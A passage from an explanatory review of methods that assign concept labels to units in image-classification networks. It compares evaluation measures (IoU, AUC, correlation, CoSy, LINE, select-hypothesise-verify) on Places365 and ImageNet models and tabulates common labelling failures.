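| Correlation | 100% | 100% |

A result near 50% in this test is no better than chance, because the score is about as likely to rise as to fall. Five measures passed on all eight sets: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1 score, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Most of the others failed because each concept appears in few images. When a concept appeared in more than 10% of images, every measure except recall could detect extra labels. But each of the 365 scene classes makes up only 0.27% of the Places365 validation set.

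IoU did less well on the network's 365 output units, where its score dropped for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. The cut-off may be the reason. If far fewer images count as active than contain the concept, IoU is almost the same as precision and barely changes when half of the marks are removed. The 99.8% result for hidden units favors IoU, because nobody knows their true concepts and the researchers treated the label with the highest IoU as correct. For both hidden and output units, they calculated IoU over whole images, so the results do not directly test the pixel-based IoU used in Network Dissection.

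Another experiment tested whether the measures gave correct labels higher scores than incorrect ones, using units whose correct labels are known. A perfect result was 1. For the output units of the Places365 network, recall, IoU and correlation all reached between 0.96 and 0.97 with human labels. But the incorrect labels were the names of other scenes, which are easy to rule out.

The measures differed much more when the researchers added broader categories to the 1,000 classes of an ImageNet vision transformer. Recall fell from 0.999 to 0.083, while correlation fell only from 1.000 to 0.940. Recall is therefore adequate for choosing between the labels "bed" and "car", but not between "bed" and "furniture".

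Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing these tests does not prove a measure is good. The tests also cover only which images activate a unit, not how the unit affects the network's output.

### Generating pictures to test a label

Researchers can also test a label on generated pictures of the concept, as Kopf and colleagues do in CoSy. Their program compares the unit's activations for these pictures and for control photographs in two ways, the AUC and the mean activation difference:

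$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean for generated pictures} - \text{mean for control photographs}}{\text{standard deviation for control photographs}}.$$

The researchers first checked CoSy on 50 output units in each of four ImageNet networks. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones between 0.44 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. CoSy can therefore distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one, at least for output units in object classifiers.

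CoSy tested labels for hidden units, including 50 in each of two networks trained on Places365. In one of these, a DenseNet-161, MILAN's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.82 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for INVERT. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses the concept with the highest AUC on labelled images, and CoSy also scores labels by AUC. Image generators struggle with phrases such as "white areas", which put MILAN at a disadvantage.

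*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) used CoSy to evaluate a new labelling method. A language model suggests a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the program records how strongly they activate the unit. The language model then uses the results so far to suggest another concept, and the process usually repeats for ten rounds. The table compares both studies' results for a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The last column gives the correlation between a unit's activations for real photographs and SigLIP's scores for how well each photograph matches the label. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP.

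| Labelling method | AUC, Kopf and colleagues | AUC, Zaigrajew and colleagues | Correlation, Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.65 | – | – |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | – | 0.84 | 0.057 |
| LINE | – | 0.94 | 0.036 |

INVERT ranked above CLIP-Dissect in one study and below it in the other, although both studies used the same test on the same layer of the same kind of network. The studies sampled different units and may have differed in their settings. Describe-and-Dissect, which has a language model summarise captions of image crops that activate the unit, tied for last on AUC but ranked first on correlation.

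All the correlations are tiny. In a linear fit, even a correlation of 0.057 would account for only about 0.3% of the variation in a unit's activations. SigLIP's scores also vary between photographs that do not contain the concept, which probably lowers the correlations. Still, a method's labels can predict very little about how units respond to ordinary photographs even when its average AUC is 0.94.

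LINE's AUC may also be higher because LINE uses the same image generator as the test. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Its correlation scores, which involve no generated images, were about the same with either generator.

Tests with generated pictures favour labels that are too narrow. CoSy treats all control photographs as examples without the concept, even if some contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such tests therefore need measures that tolerate unmarked examples of the concept, and that these measures cannot detect a label that leaves out most of what activates the unit. For a unit that responds to bedrooms in general, the label "bunk bed" would score very well. "Nightstand" could also score well, because a generator asked for a nightstand will probably draw a bedroom around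 it.

### Select, hypothesise and verify

The method of Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, uses generated pictures to discard labels as well as to score them. Published in March 2026, it has three steps:

1. Select units that respond strongly to a few images and weakly to most. The 99th percentile of a unit's activations must be more than ten times its median. The program keeps the top 20 images for each selected unit.
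2. Hypothesise. The program crops these images to the regions that activate the unit, sorts the crops into groups that look alike, and uses CLIP to choose two concepts for each group. A polysemantic unit can therefore have several labels.
3. Verify each label by generating pictures of it and calculating the activation rate, which is the share of pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probing images do.

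On the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the average activation rate was 85.8%, compared with 58.3% for CLIP-Dissect, when both methods used Broden's concepts as candidate labels. Only 1% of the probing images activate a unit strongly enough to count, so even 58.3% is far above chance.

The comparison is less favourable to the new method than it looks. The program calculates the average rate, discards every label below it, and averages the rest. If four labels had rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, their average would be 60%. Discarding the last two would raise it to 85% without improving any label.

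In an experiment on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the full method averaged 86.3%, compared with 72.9% without the verification step and 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. The first two steps alone therefore seem to produce better labels than CLIP-Dissect, although part of that gain may come from leaving out units that are hard to label.

The activation rate is also a form of precision, since it measures how often pictures of the concept activate the unit, not how much of the unit's activity the concept accounts for. The rule for confirming labels in concept induction has the same limitation. Ji and colleagues reduce the problem by allowing several labels per unit, but the labels still come from only 20 images.

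Removing the labelled object from a real photograph avoids some of these problems, because the rest of the scene stays the same. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this with an image-editing model on Places365 photographs. Removing a volcano and a steam train reduced the activations of the units with those labels almost to zero. In other cases, the model failed to remove the object or introduced errors, so it was unclear whether the label or the edit was wrong.

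### The main kinds of failure

| What goes wrong | How to detect it | Methods most affected |
|---|---|---|
| The probing images lack the right concept | Label the unit again with a different dataset | Network Dissection, logical formulas, concept induction |
| The label is too broad | Count how many images with the concept leave the unit inactive | Human labelling from top images, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect |
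| The label is too narrow, or names one of several concepts | Check what share of all the images that activate the unit contain the concept | Single-word labels, and labels tested only with generated or searched-for pictures |
| The label fits only the strongest responses | Calculate the correlation over all images, or label each range of activations separately | All methods that use only the top activations |
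| The label names something that usually appears alongside the real cause | Remove or add the concept while keeping the rest of the scene | All methods, including probes and TCAV |
| The image generator draws the concept badly | Inspect the pictures and repeat the test with another generator | CoSy, LINE, and select, hypothesise and verify |
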